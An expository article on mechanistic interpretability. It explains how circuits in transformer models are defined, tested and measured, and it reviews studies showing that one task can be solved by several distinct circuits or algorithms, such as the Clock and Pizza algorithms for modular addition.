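# Multiple circuits for one task, and why some are much harder to find than others

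## What a circuit is and what it means for one to be hard to find

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that carries out one particular task, such as completing a repeated phrase or making a verb agree with its subject. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out the step-by-step computation inside a network from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features (internal signals that respond to some property of the input, such as a curve) and the weighted connections between them. Researchers have since applied the idea to the transformer, the kind of network behind present-day language models.

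A network can often solve a task with more than one circuit. Two circuits may be equally accurate and equally large, yet one may be far harder to find. Whether this is true in a given case depends on what counts as a different circuit, how we measure size, and who or what is searching.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. At each position, the model holds a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The working parts of the model pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

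Those working parts are of two kinds. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it forms a query, compares the query with a key at that position and every earlier one, and copies over content (the value) from wherever the match is good. An MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the content of one position at a time. Both read from the stream and add their result back into it, so that each layer of the model amounts to one line of arithmetic:

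stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of the layer's heads + output of the layer's MLP block

The final state of the stream is therefore the sum of the original encoding and everything the components have added. This lets an analyst draw the model as a graph. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw an edge to a component from each term in its input, so a component that takes *a* + *b* receives one edge from *a* and another from *b*. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads that has become the field's standard test model, every head receives an edge from every component in earlier layers. Every MLP block receives those edges plus edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives an edge from everything. The result is the computation graph, and a circuit is a subset of its edges together with the components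 they join.

To check that a candidate circuit does the task, the analyst has to disable the rest of the model. Removing a component's contribution is called ablation, and the analyst can do it by replacing the component's value with zero, its average over many inputs, or the value it takes on some other input. The choice affects the result. Chen and colleagues point out that many published circuits stop working when the analyst sets everything outside them to zero, because values taken from another input still carry much of the original information.

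Borrowing values is also a test, known as activation patching or an interchange intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The analyst runs the original prompt and stores every internal value, runs an altered prompt that lacks the crucial information, and then reruns one of the two prompts with one component's value taken from the other run. The component was necessary if the altered value makes the model fail on the original prompt, and sufficient if the original value makes it succeed on the altered prompt.

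A circuit is faithful when it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task with everything else ablated. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, requires the circuit's performance to stay within a small margin ε of the full model's. Whether a circuit counts as faithful therefore depends on the margin, the performance measure, the ablation method and which parts of the model the analyst leaves active. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, although the discovery method selected only some of them, so they test a larger subgraph than the one they report. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

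### Four ways in which two solutions can differ

In a small copying task, a language model reads "red fox blue owl red" and should predict "fox", because "fox" followed "red" the last time. Language models contain attention heads, called induction heads, that do this. They attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token and raise its probability.

Two models could differ only in their weights, and nobody would then say they had different circuits. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If you rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the new weights look unrelated to the old ones, but the model's output is the same for every input.

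Two circuits for the same task could differ in location. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) fed GPT-2 short, repeated sequences of random tokens and scored every head on how closely it followed the induction pattern. Several heads scored high, and the highest was L5H1, in layer 5. If the model were trained again, its best induction head might carry out the same steps in a different layer.

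A difference in algorithm goes deeper. Ji-An and colleagues lay out two ways of copying, both of which use one head in an early layer and one in a later layer. Number the tokens of the example from 1 to 5:

- In K-composition, the early head attaches to each position a record of the token before it, so position 2 holds "fox" and also the information that "red" came just before. At position 5 the later head uses the current token, "red", as its query, finds the matching record at position 2, and copies "fox". The early head's output has gone into the *key*, hence the K.
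- In Q-composition, the early head works at position 5. It matches the current "red" with the earlier "red" and writes down where that was: position 1. The later head takes this address as its *query*, attends one position further on, and copies "fox".

The two algorithms produce the same answer with the same number of heads, but their intermediate results differ, and an interchange intervention can reveal the difference. Swapping the early head's output at position 5 should redirect the copying only under Q-composition, and swapping it at position 2 should do so only under K-composition. There is evidence of both algorithms in trained models, though the architecture limits which one a model can use. Q-composition needs position codes in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has and many later designs lack. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 uses Q-composition,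 whereas all the induction heads in the small models that the same researchers had studied before relied on K-composition.

The remaining difference is in how circuits behave on inputs outside the training data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which each sequence consists of filler tokens, a trigger, the answer, more filler, and the trigger again. In the training data, the two stretches of filler always have equal length. With three filler tokens in each stretch, the sequence is 9 tokens long and the answer is in the middle, at position 5, so a model can reach 100 per cent accuracy by copying the middle token without identifying the trigger. An induction head also reaches 100 per cent. If the second stretch has five filler tokens instead, the sequence is 11 tokens long and its middle is position 6, so the positional shortcut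 copies filler, while the induction head still copies the answer from position 5. Sun draws a similar contrast for parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A model that learned one procedure for all lengths could keep working on longer strings, but a model that learned a separate procedure for each length must fail beyond some length, because it has room for only finitely many procedures.

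If two solutions behave differently on new inputs, their algorithms must differ, because the same steps on the same input give the same result. But different algorithms can also behave the same way on new inputs, as the two forms of composition show. A difference in weights or location alone is not evidence that the algorithms differ.

### Equal in size, by which measure?

Whether two circuits that do the same job are equal in size depends on the unit used to measure them. The most common unit in work on transformers is the edge, but the number of edges depends on how the analyst draws the graph. For GPT-2 small, the rule above gives 11,611 edges if each head is a single node, and 32,491 if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. Chen and colleagues report a circuit of 1,158 edges as 3.56 per cent of the total, which fits only the larger count; on the smaller one, it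 would be about 10 per cent. Sun splits each head into four nodes and counts more than 79,000 edges for gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters.

Counting parameters (individual weights) instead of nodes or edges can change how circuits rank by size. An attention head in GPT-2 small has four matrices of 64 by 768 numbers, or 196,608 weights. An MLP block has about 4.7 million, as many as 24 heads. Each is one node in the graph, so one circuit can have many times more parameters than another with the same number of nodes and edges.

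Theoretical computer science usually measures circuit size in gates, which are elementary operations such as AND, OR and XOR. The number of gates depends on the algorithm, not on the network that runs it. The parity of three bits takes two XOR gates, however many neurons a given model uses to compute it. Weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is purely a property of the network. Multiplying a head's value matrix by ten and dividing its output matrix by ten changes the norm but not what the head computes. Weight norm is still worth considering because it is one of the candidates for predicting which solution training will favour. Calling two circuits equal in size means little without specifying the measure, since circuits with the same number of gates may have very different norms.

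### Who is searching, and how the cost grows

"Finding" a circuit can mean learning it during training or, for an analyst, locating it in an existing model. Training sets the weights that implement the circuit by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error on some examples. The effort this takes is measured in examples or steps, while the analyst's effort is measured mostly in runs of the model.

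The analyst's problem is hard if taken literally, because the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small allow 2 to the power of 32,491 subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. Sun describes the exact search for a minimal circuit as intractable, and all working methods approximate it. How hard a circuit is for an analyst to find also doesn't determine how hard it is for training to find. Training may quickly settle on a circuit that no analyst manages to isolate. An analyst can also know a circuit completely when training has never found it and perhaps never would, because a tool called Tracr compiles human-written programs directly into transformer weights.

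For either searcher, one circuit is *exponentially harder* to find than another when its search cost grows exponentially with the size of the task while the other's grows only polynomially, that is, like some fixed power of the size. Take two imaginary circuits, A and B, for a task on *n* input bits, and let their search costs be 1,000 × *n*² and 2ⁿ steps:

| Task size *n* | Steps to find A | Steps to find B | B's cost divided by A's |
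|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 400,000 | 1,048,576 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 1,600,000 | about 1.1 trillion | about 690,000 |
| 80 | 6,400,000 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |

"Exponentially harder" describes a family of tasks of increasing size, so supporting the claim requires either measurements at several sizes or a proof that covers all of them. At *n* = 10, the "exponentially harder" circuit is a hundred times easier to find, and a researcher who measured only that size would report the opposite of the truth. One who measured only *n* = 40 would find a large ratio but couldn't tell whether it came from exponential growth or a large constant.

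Which quantity is growing also matters. In sparse parity, the answer depends on whether an odd number of *k* unknown positions, among *n* bits, are 1. Every candidate circuit has the same size, *k* − 1 XOR gates, and the searcher has to find the right set of positions. With *k* fixed at 3, there are 1,140 possible sets when *n* is 20 and 9,880 when *n* is 40, which is polynomial growth. If *k* is always half of *n*, the number of sets grows from 184,756 to about 138 billion over the same range. These figures only count the candidates, and a clever method need not try them one by one.

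### Universality and the single circuit

Much of the early work on circuits assumed that different circuits for the same task would be rare. In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative. The third is now known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence for it, which they called "anecdotal", was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned regions, had appeared in four image-recognition architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They wrote that a proper test would characterise features over several layers in several models, then show that the same weight structure connects them in each. They thought researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in its strongest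 form, but would have to pick a few socially important models to study if it was mostly false.

Universality is a claim about different networks, and it leaves open how many circuits for a task each network contains, since every model might contain the same two. The idea that there is just one has other sources, including the first transformers that anyone took apart, which were tiny and looked simple. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the only significant composition seemed to run from a single early head to the induction heads. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of this composition, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also composed with another early head. A footnote in the original paper had already mentioned that models with position codes in the residual stream could use a second algorithm for induction.

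The way researchers write about and test circuits then reinforced the assumption that a model has only one circuit for each task. Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that papers refer to "the IOI circuit", after indirect object identification, the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" with "Mary". Chen and colleagues call the assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis and dispute it, citing circuits within one model that overlap little. They also find the assumption built into the benchmarks. Some benchmarks score a discovery method by how closely its output matches one circuit planted in advance. Others reward the smallest subgraph that still does the task, as if further compression must lead to a unique core. An analyst who runs such a method once and scores the result in either way will not find a second circuit, even if the model contains one.

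## Training several models on one task and comparing their algorithms

The most direct way to look for a second circuit is to train several networks on the same task, varying the architecture or the seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data). The analyst keeps the networks that reach the same accuracy on new examples, reverse-engineers each one, and compares the steps they use. Without matched accuracies, two networks may look different only because one is half-trained.

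If two models that differ only in their random seed learn different algorithms, their architecture can learn either one, and which one it learns depends on chance. The algorithms may also differ because the models have different architectures, each of which permits a different algorithm.

The best-known case is addition modulo *p*. The network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to *p* − 1 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by *p*. On a clock face *p* is 12, and 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with *p* = 59, which gives 3,481 possible inputs, few enough to check every one. They used 80 per cent of the inputs for training and kept only the runs that scored 100 per cent on the rest.

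### Two ways to add on a circle

In many of these networks, the embedding (the list of numbers that represents an input token) places the input numbers around a circle. The number *a* is at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, so its coordinates are (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The whole number *k*, called the frequency, determines how far apart *a* and *a* + 1 are on the circle.

Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered one such network, and Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm they described the Clock. It adds the two angles, using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum:

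cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*. Attention can compute these products because a head multiplies the content it reads from one token by a weight that depends on both tokens. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by taking the dot product of the result with (cos *wc*, sin *wc*), which equals cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

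The Pizza algorithm does without multiplication. It averages the two embeddings, and the formulas for adding two sines or two cosines give

average = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The average is a point inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum share this line, but they can be on opposite sides of the centre. With *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, the average of 1 and 3 points towards 60°, while the average of 6 and 10, which also add up to 4, points towards 240°. The network therefore has to ignore the side and double the angle. Taking absolute values does both, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. An absolute value is cheap for an MLP block whose neurons are ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The score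 for *c* is then approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The table shows two sums on a 12-hour clock that both have the answer 4, with Pizza scores calculated using the absolute-value approximation.

| Step | 1 + 3 | 5 + 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles | 30° and 90° | 150° and 330° |
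| Clock: result of multiplying | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| Clock: scores for 3, 4 and 5 | 0.866, 1, 0.866 | 0.866, 1, 0.866 |
| Pizza: average | (0.433, 0.75) | (0, 0) |
| Pizza: after the absolute values | (−0.317, 0.612) | (0, 0) |
| Pizza: scores for 3, 4 and 5 | 0.612, 0.689, 0.581 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both algorithms get 1 + 3 right. The Pizza fails on 5 + 11 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre, which is also the average of 1 and 7 or of 2 and 8. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor is unavoidable for any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* that treats the two alike.

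When *p* is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. At *p* = 59, the worst pairs keep only 2.7 per cent of the full signal. A network can compensate by running several Pizzas at different frequencies and adding up their scores, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. One network that Zhong and colleagues examined had circles with *k* = 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 26, these circles keep 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34 of the full signal, so the second and third still provide a usable signal. The network was right on 32.8 per cent of inputs with only one of its circles left, while with three it reached 91.4 per cent in one test and 99.7 per cent in another.

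The same network contained three more circles, each with a frequency that brought pairs of points nearly opposite each other on one main circle close together. These extra circles appeared early in training, but deleting them from the finished network reduced performance by only 0.3 percentage points.

The Clock also benefits from several frequencies. With one frequency and *p* = 59, the right answer scores only 0.006 higher than the next best. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on how fast this lead grows when a network adds cosine scores at random frequencies. For *p* = 59, their formula gives five frequencies a lead of more than 0.5 with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and they found this logarithmic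 growth in trained networks of several architectures.

### Telling the two apart in a trained network

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention gave every token the same weight, so it could only add the embeddings together. They expected the ordinary network to use the Clock algorithm, and found that the other used the Pizza algorithm.

One of their tests, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to a small change in the embedding of *a* and to the same change in the embedding of *b*. If the network uses only the average of the two embeddings, the responses are identical and the measure is 1. For an ideal Clock, differentiating the score gives two arrows separated by the angle *w*(*a* − *b*), so their similarity averages zero over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 0.99. The ordinary one scored 0.33, which rules out a plain Pizza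 but is also clearly above the zero expected of an ideal Clock.

A second measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 when the correct answer's score depends mostly on the difference *a* − *b* and near 1 when the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues also isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to the resulting scores. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

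These tests identify an algorithm mainly from the network's outputs and their sensitivity to the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the MLP block's output for every possible input, which shows that the block doubles the angle but not how its weights do so.

Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention to find out which settings favour which algorithm. The blend is α*M* + (1 − α)*J*, where *M* is the network's own matrix of attention weights, *J* is a matrix of ones, and α is the attention rate. Networks learned Pizzas at low rates and Clocks at high rates, with a clear transition in between. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks. They attribute this to the extra width making the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number.

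The architecture influences which algorithm a network learns but does not determine it. Zhong and colleagues obtained a network that counted as a Pizza on both measures after several tries with full attention and a width of 1,024, eight times their usual width. In another run with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

Most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy met the criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks' algorithms for later study. All the experiments used *p* = 59, so they show which algorithm training tends to produce at that size, but not how the difficulty of finding either one grows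 with *p*.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

The claim that the Clock and the Pizza are the same has two versions, and the weaker came first. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits may be very different, but argue that both carry out one abstract procedure, which they liken to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency plays the role of one division. It favours a spread-out set of candidates that includes the right answer, and adding up the frequencies leaves the one candidate that all of them favour. On this view, how a circuit computes its contribution at each frequency is an implementation detail, much as a programmer can write one search procedure with either of two data structures.

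Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are equivalent. Their starting point is the input to each MLP neuron, which in trained networks is close to the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*:

input to the neuron = cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

If the two shifts φ and ψ are equal in every neuron with a given frequency, the inputs to the whole group depend on only two quantities, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*, which are twice the Pizza's average. Plotted for all pairs of *a* and *b*, these quantities fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the inputs depend on all four sines and cosines, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues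 treat the two shapes as one family. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle.

That last result follows from the assumption, because a sum of separate waves in *a* and *b* contains none of the products that define the Clock. The case therefore depends on measurements of real networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found a disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation among neuron inputs at one frequency. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

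They then trained 703 networks of each architecture, according to their appendix, and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. The resulting distributions for ordinary and constant attention were 0.02 to 0.03 apart on their distance measure. Both were about 0.2 away from the distribution for networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together and form a torus.

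The appendix by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also has evidence on the other side. Gradient symmetricity still separated networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention, with some overlap. In the ordinary networks, a few neurons in the first MLP layer carried an additional wave in *a* + *b*, a trace of multiplication. They describe the attention there as a weak non-linearity. An earlier observation by Zhong and colleagues is also hard to explain by averaging alone. When they reduced their ordinary network to a single circle, its accuracy didn't depend on *a* − *b*, whereas a lone Pizza should fail on nearly opposite pairs.

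The Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two depending on the level of description. They combine frequencies in the same way, but their steps differ. The input pairs (1, 3) and (5, 11) produce identical intermediate values after the Clock's multiplication but not after the Pizza's averaging. Whether any trained network follows the Clock's steps is an empirical question, and the disc in the released network is strong evidence against a pure Clock. Most plausibly, networks with ordinary attention average the embeddings much as the Pizza does and add a varying amount of multiplication.

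If that is right, the attention rate controls how much of one ingredient the network uses, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two algorithms is harder to find. However, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) still cites the Clock and the Pizza as mechanistically different solutions, which is the older view.

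### Two ways to keep track of a shuffle

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives better evidence for two algorithms. In its task, a language model reads a series of shuffles of three or five objects and has to output the current order after each shuffle. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and was already trained on ordinary text, and learned the task from sequences of 100 shuffles.

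A model that applied the shuffles one at a time would need roughly one layer for each. The associative algorithm, as Li and colleagues call it, combines neighbouring shuffles instead. After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of the last two shuffles, after two layers the last four, and after *l* layers the last 2 to the power of *l*, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. This works because shuffles can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

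Other models used a parity-associative algorithm. Any shuffle is equivalent to a series of swaps between two objects, and for a given shuffle the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. By counting the odd shuffles so far, a model can tell whether the current order is even or odd, which eliminates half of the possible orders (three of six for three objects, or 60 of 120 for five). The model can do this in a fixed number of early layers. It then works out the rest by merging.

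Li and colleagues used activation patching to distinguish the two kinds of model. They changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original internal values at every position up to some cut-off, one layer at a time. In both kinds of model, the stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the models merge shuffles. But in the parity-associative models, restoring an intermediate stretch produced answers with the wrong parity. Linear classifiers trained on the models' internal values also separated the two kinds. They could recover parity from the early-to-middle layers of the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer of the associative models, or not at all.

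The two kinds of model also failed differently on sequences longer than those in training. In the associative models, accuracy on the order and accuracy on its parity fell below 98 per cent at the same length. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct at longer lengths than the order did. The associative models generally coped better with longer sequences, and they also tended to learn faster and reach a lower loss, so here the more robust algorithm was usually the easier one for training to find. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they looked for are necessary signs of each algorithm and do not prove that a model uses it in exactly the form described. Even so, several independent tests agree on which models belong to which group, and no such agreement has been shown for the Clock and the Pizza.

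The order of the training data was sometimes enough to change the outcome when everything else stayed the same. Other factors shifted the odds:

- GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had first trained on text.
- Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had trained on text and towards the parity-associative one if they had not.
- Model size had little effect.

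Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. When they first trained a fresh model to predict only the parity, it then learned the parity-associative algorithm. The same training had this effect on Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. Fresh models always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents where certain shuffles tended to occur together. Training first on documents made of random shuffles had no effect.

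### Similar loss, different behaviour

Loss, the error that training reduces, is a poor guide to whether two models use the same algorithm. In a small informal experiment, two toy transformers learned to predict 24-letter strings made of a six-letter block repeated four times. One model had two ordinary attention layers. The other had a single layer with smeared keys, a modification that mixes each position's key with the previous position's key, so that one layer can do what an induction head normally requires two layers to do. On new strings of the same kind, the two-layer model had a loss of 1.40 and the one-layer model had a loss of 1.24.

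The weights of the single-layer model suggested that it copied the letter five places back, which is always the next letter when a block of six repeats, and lowered the probability of the few most recent letters. The two-layer model seemed to copy the next letter from the place where it first occurred, although this interpretation was more tentative. If these interpretations are right, then given a string that opens with XYZRST followed by ABCDEF, the single-layer model should continue with ABCDEF and the two-layer model should go back to XYZRST.

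| Continuation (12 letters) | Loss, single layer | Loss, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRST twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEF twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Both predictions were right, but the single-layer model had only a mild preference, whereas the two-layer model almost entirely ruled out the more recent block. The experiment compared one model of each architecture, and their original losses differed by about 13 per cent. It therefore shows that models with similar losses can differ greatly, but not that changing the seed would produce such a difference.

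### Persistence across training and scale

All of these networks learned one narrow task, at least in the final stage of training. Results are more consistent for language models trained only to predict ordinary text. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They studied circuits for four simple tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John.

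The heads that performed the tasks kept changing during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head raised the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as the days of the week, until a head in a later layer took over this function towards the end of training. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed as the heads switched roles.

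Tigges and colleagues also examined whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M solves IOI. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output or lowers the probability of the repeated one. For each link in this chain, they compared the effect of disabling the relevant heads with the effect of disabling everything that could feed into the same point. The heads in the chain generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of the effect, and those in the last group for more than 70 per cent. These shares stayed stable once the circuit formed, and they were also high in the larger models. The main difference was that Pythia-160M lacked a type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated tokens.

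This is good evidence that the algorithm can stay the same when heads are replaced, but weaker evidence that the task has only one algorithm. Tigges and colleagues measured how much a known chain of steps contributed, and its share of 50 to 70 per cent leaves room for another route. They tested the algorithm's stability only for IOI. They also varied the amount of training and model size, whereas the experiments on modular addition and shuffles varied the architecture or the seed. All the Pythia models share an architecture and a training set, which may partly explain their agreement.

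Tigges and colleagues thought the results might differ for harder tasks, which allow more solutions. Li and colleagues' experiments a year later partly test this. They used models from the same family, but trained them directly on the task. Size again made little difference to the algorithm, but changing only the order of the training data could change which of the two algorithms a model learned.

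## Finding more than one circuit inside a single trained model

The comparisons so far were between networks and mostly assigned one algorithm to each. A single network might also contain several circuits for the same task, and an analyst can look for them without training another network. If the network is small enough, the analyst can test every possible circuit.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

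Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for multiple circuits in a small network trained on XOR, the task of outputting 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Its 18 connections allow 262,144 subsets, and each further connection would double that number. They ran each candidate subset with the rest of the network removed and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. A circuit counts even if it contains a smaller one that also works, so these are not 85 separate routes through the network.

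Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. An interpretation was valid if the gates fitted the neurons' activations on all the validation data. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Some of these arise because the analyst can choose where to draw the line between "0" and "1". In another XOR network they describe, for example, one first-layer neuron has an activation above 0.321 only when both inputs are 0, and above −0.003 unless both are 1. The neuron is a NOR gate if the line is at 0.321 and a NAND gate if it is at −0.003. This choice affects which gates fit the neurons in later layers, so the options multiply. Many of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be different ways of rounding the same signals, which leaves open whether they are different mechanisms.

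The opposite approach is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each formula, they matched the intermediate steps with groups of neurons and ran interchange interventions. An alignment was perfect if every swap changed the network's output exactly as the same swap would change the formula's output. They found 159 perfect alignments, with at least one for each formula. In the other network, they tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth. Four of them had perfect alignments, 12 in total.

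When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpretation. However, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform a huge number of tasks with the same weights, so they might also have fewer duplicate explanations.

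Méloux and colleagues also looked at a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could enumerate the circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked.

### Searching a second time with a penalty

GPT-2 small is much too large for this, so Chen and colleagues search it by gradient descent. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train a mask, which is a set of on/off switches for the 32,491 edges. The procedure extends an existing method called DiscoGP:

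1. Each edge receives an adjustable number. A formula with some random noise turns this number into a score between 0 and 1, and the edge is on if the score is above 0.5. An edge that is off transmits zero.
2. The masked model runs on examples of the task, and the analyst calculates a loss with three parts. The fidelity part rewards a mask whose edges do the task. The sparsity part rewards a mask with few edges. The completeness part rewards a mask that leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task.
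3. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers until the mask settles, and the edges that are on form the first circuit.
4. The search starts again with an additional penalty on edges that an earlier circuit already uses.

If *R* is the set of edges already used and *l* is an edge's adjustable number, the penalty is

overlap penalty = (sum of σ(*l*) over all edges in *R*) / (number of edges in the model)

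where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty makes it more costly to reuse an edge but does not rule it out.

Chen and colleagues report two circuits for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gets every prompt right on its own, and they share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. The same procedure produced pairs of circuits for eight other datasets. Seven test grammar, for example whether the model prefers "herself" to "himself" after "Margaret is describing", and one tests completing documentation in Python code. The overlaps ranged from 5.1 to 11.0 per cent, and every circuit scored at least 91 per cent.

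The circuits differ more in their edges than in their nodes. Circuits A and B each use about 70 per cent of the model's nodes, and the overlap between their nodes is 64.2 per cent. This is unsurprising, since the loss penalises edges but not nodes.

### Is the overlap as low as chance?

A and B share 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to the chance level. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 edges, and 95 per cent of such pairs would share between 33 and 59. A and B overlap this much even though the search for the second circuit was penalised for every shared edge. Other pairs overlap much more. Chen and colleagues also ran two series of 20 searches for IOI, one with the penalty and one in which only the random seed changed. The table includes the first two circuits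 from each series.

| Pair of IOI circuits | Edges in each | Shared edges | Expected by chance | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 | 4.1% |
| First two of the series with the penalty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 27 | 12.9% |
| First two of the series without it | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 | 18.5% |

The circuits from two ordinary runs of the method therefore share about 11 times as many edges as expected by chance. The search is clearly more likely to select some edges than others, but more than 80 per cent of each circuit's edges do not appear in the other.

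The 20 searches with the penalty found circuits with an average of 928.5 edges and an accuracy of 99.6 per cent. The number of edges shared by every circuit found so far fell from 213 after two searches to 59 after four, 17 after eleven and 11 after sixteen, then stayed at 11 for the last four. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core, but 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Together, the circuits also use only 7,382 different edges, about half of the 14,300 that independent random selections would cover.

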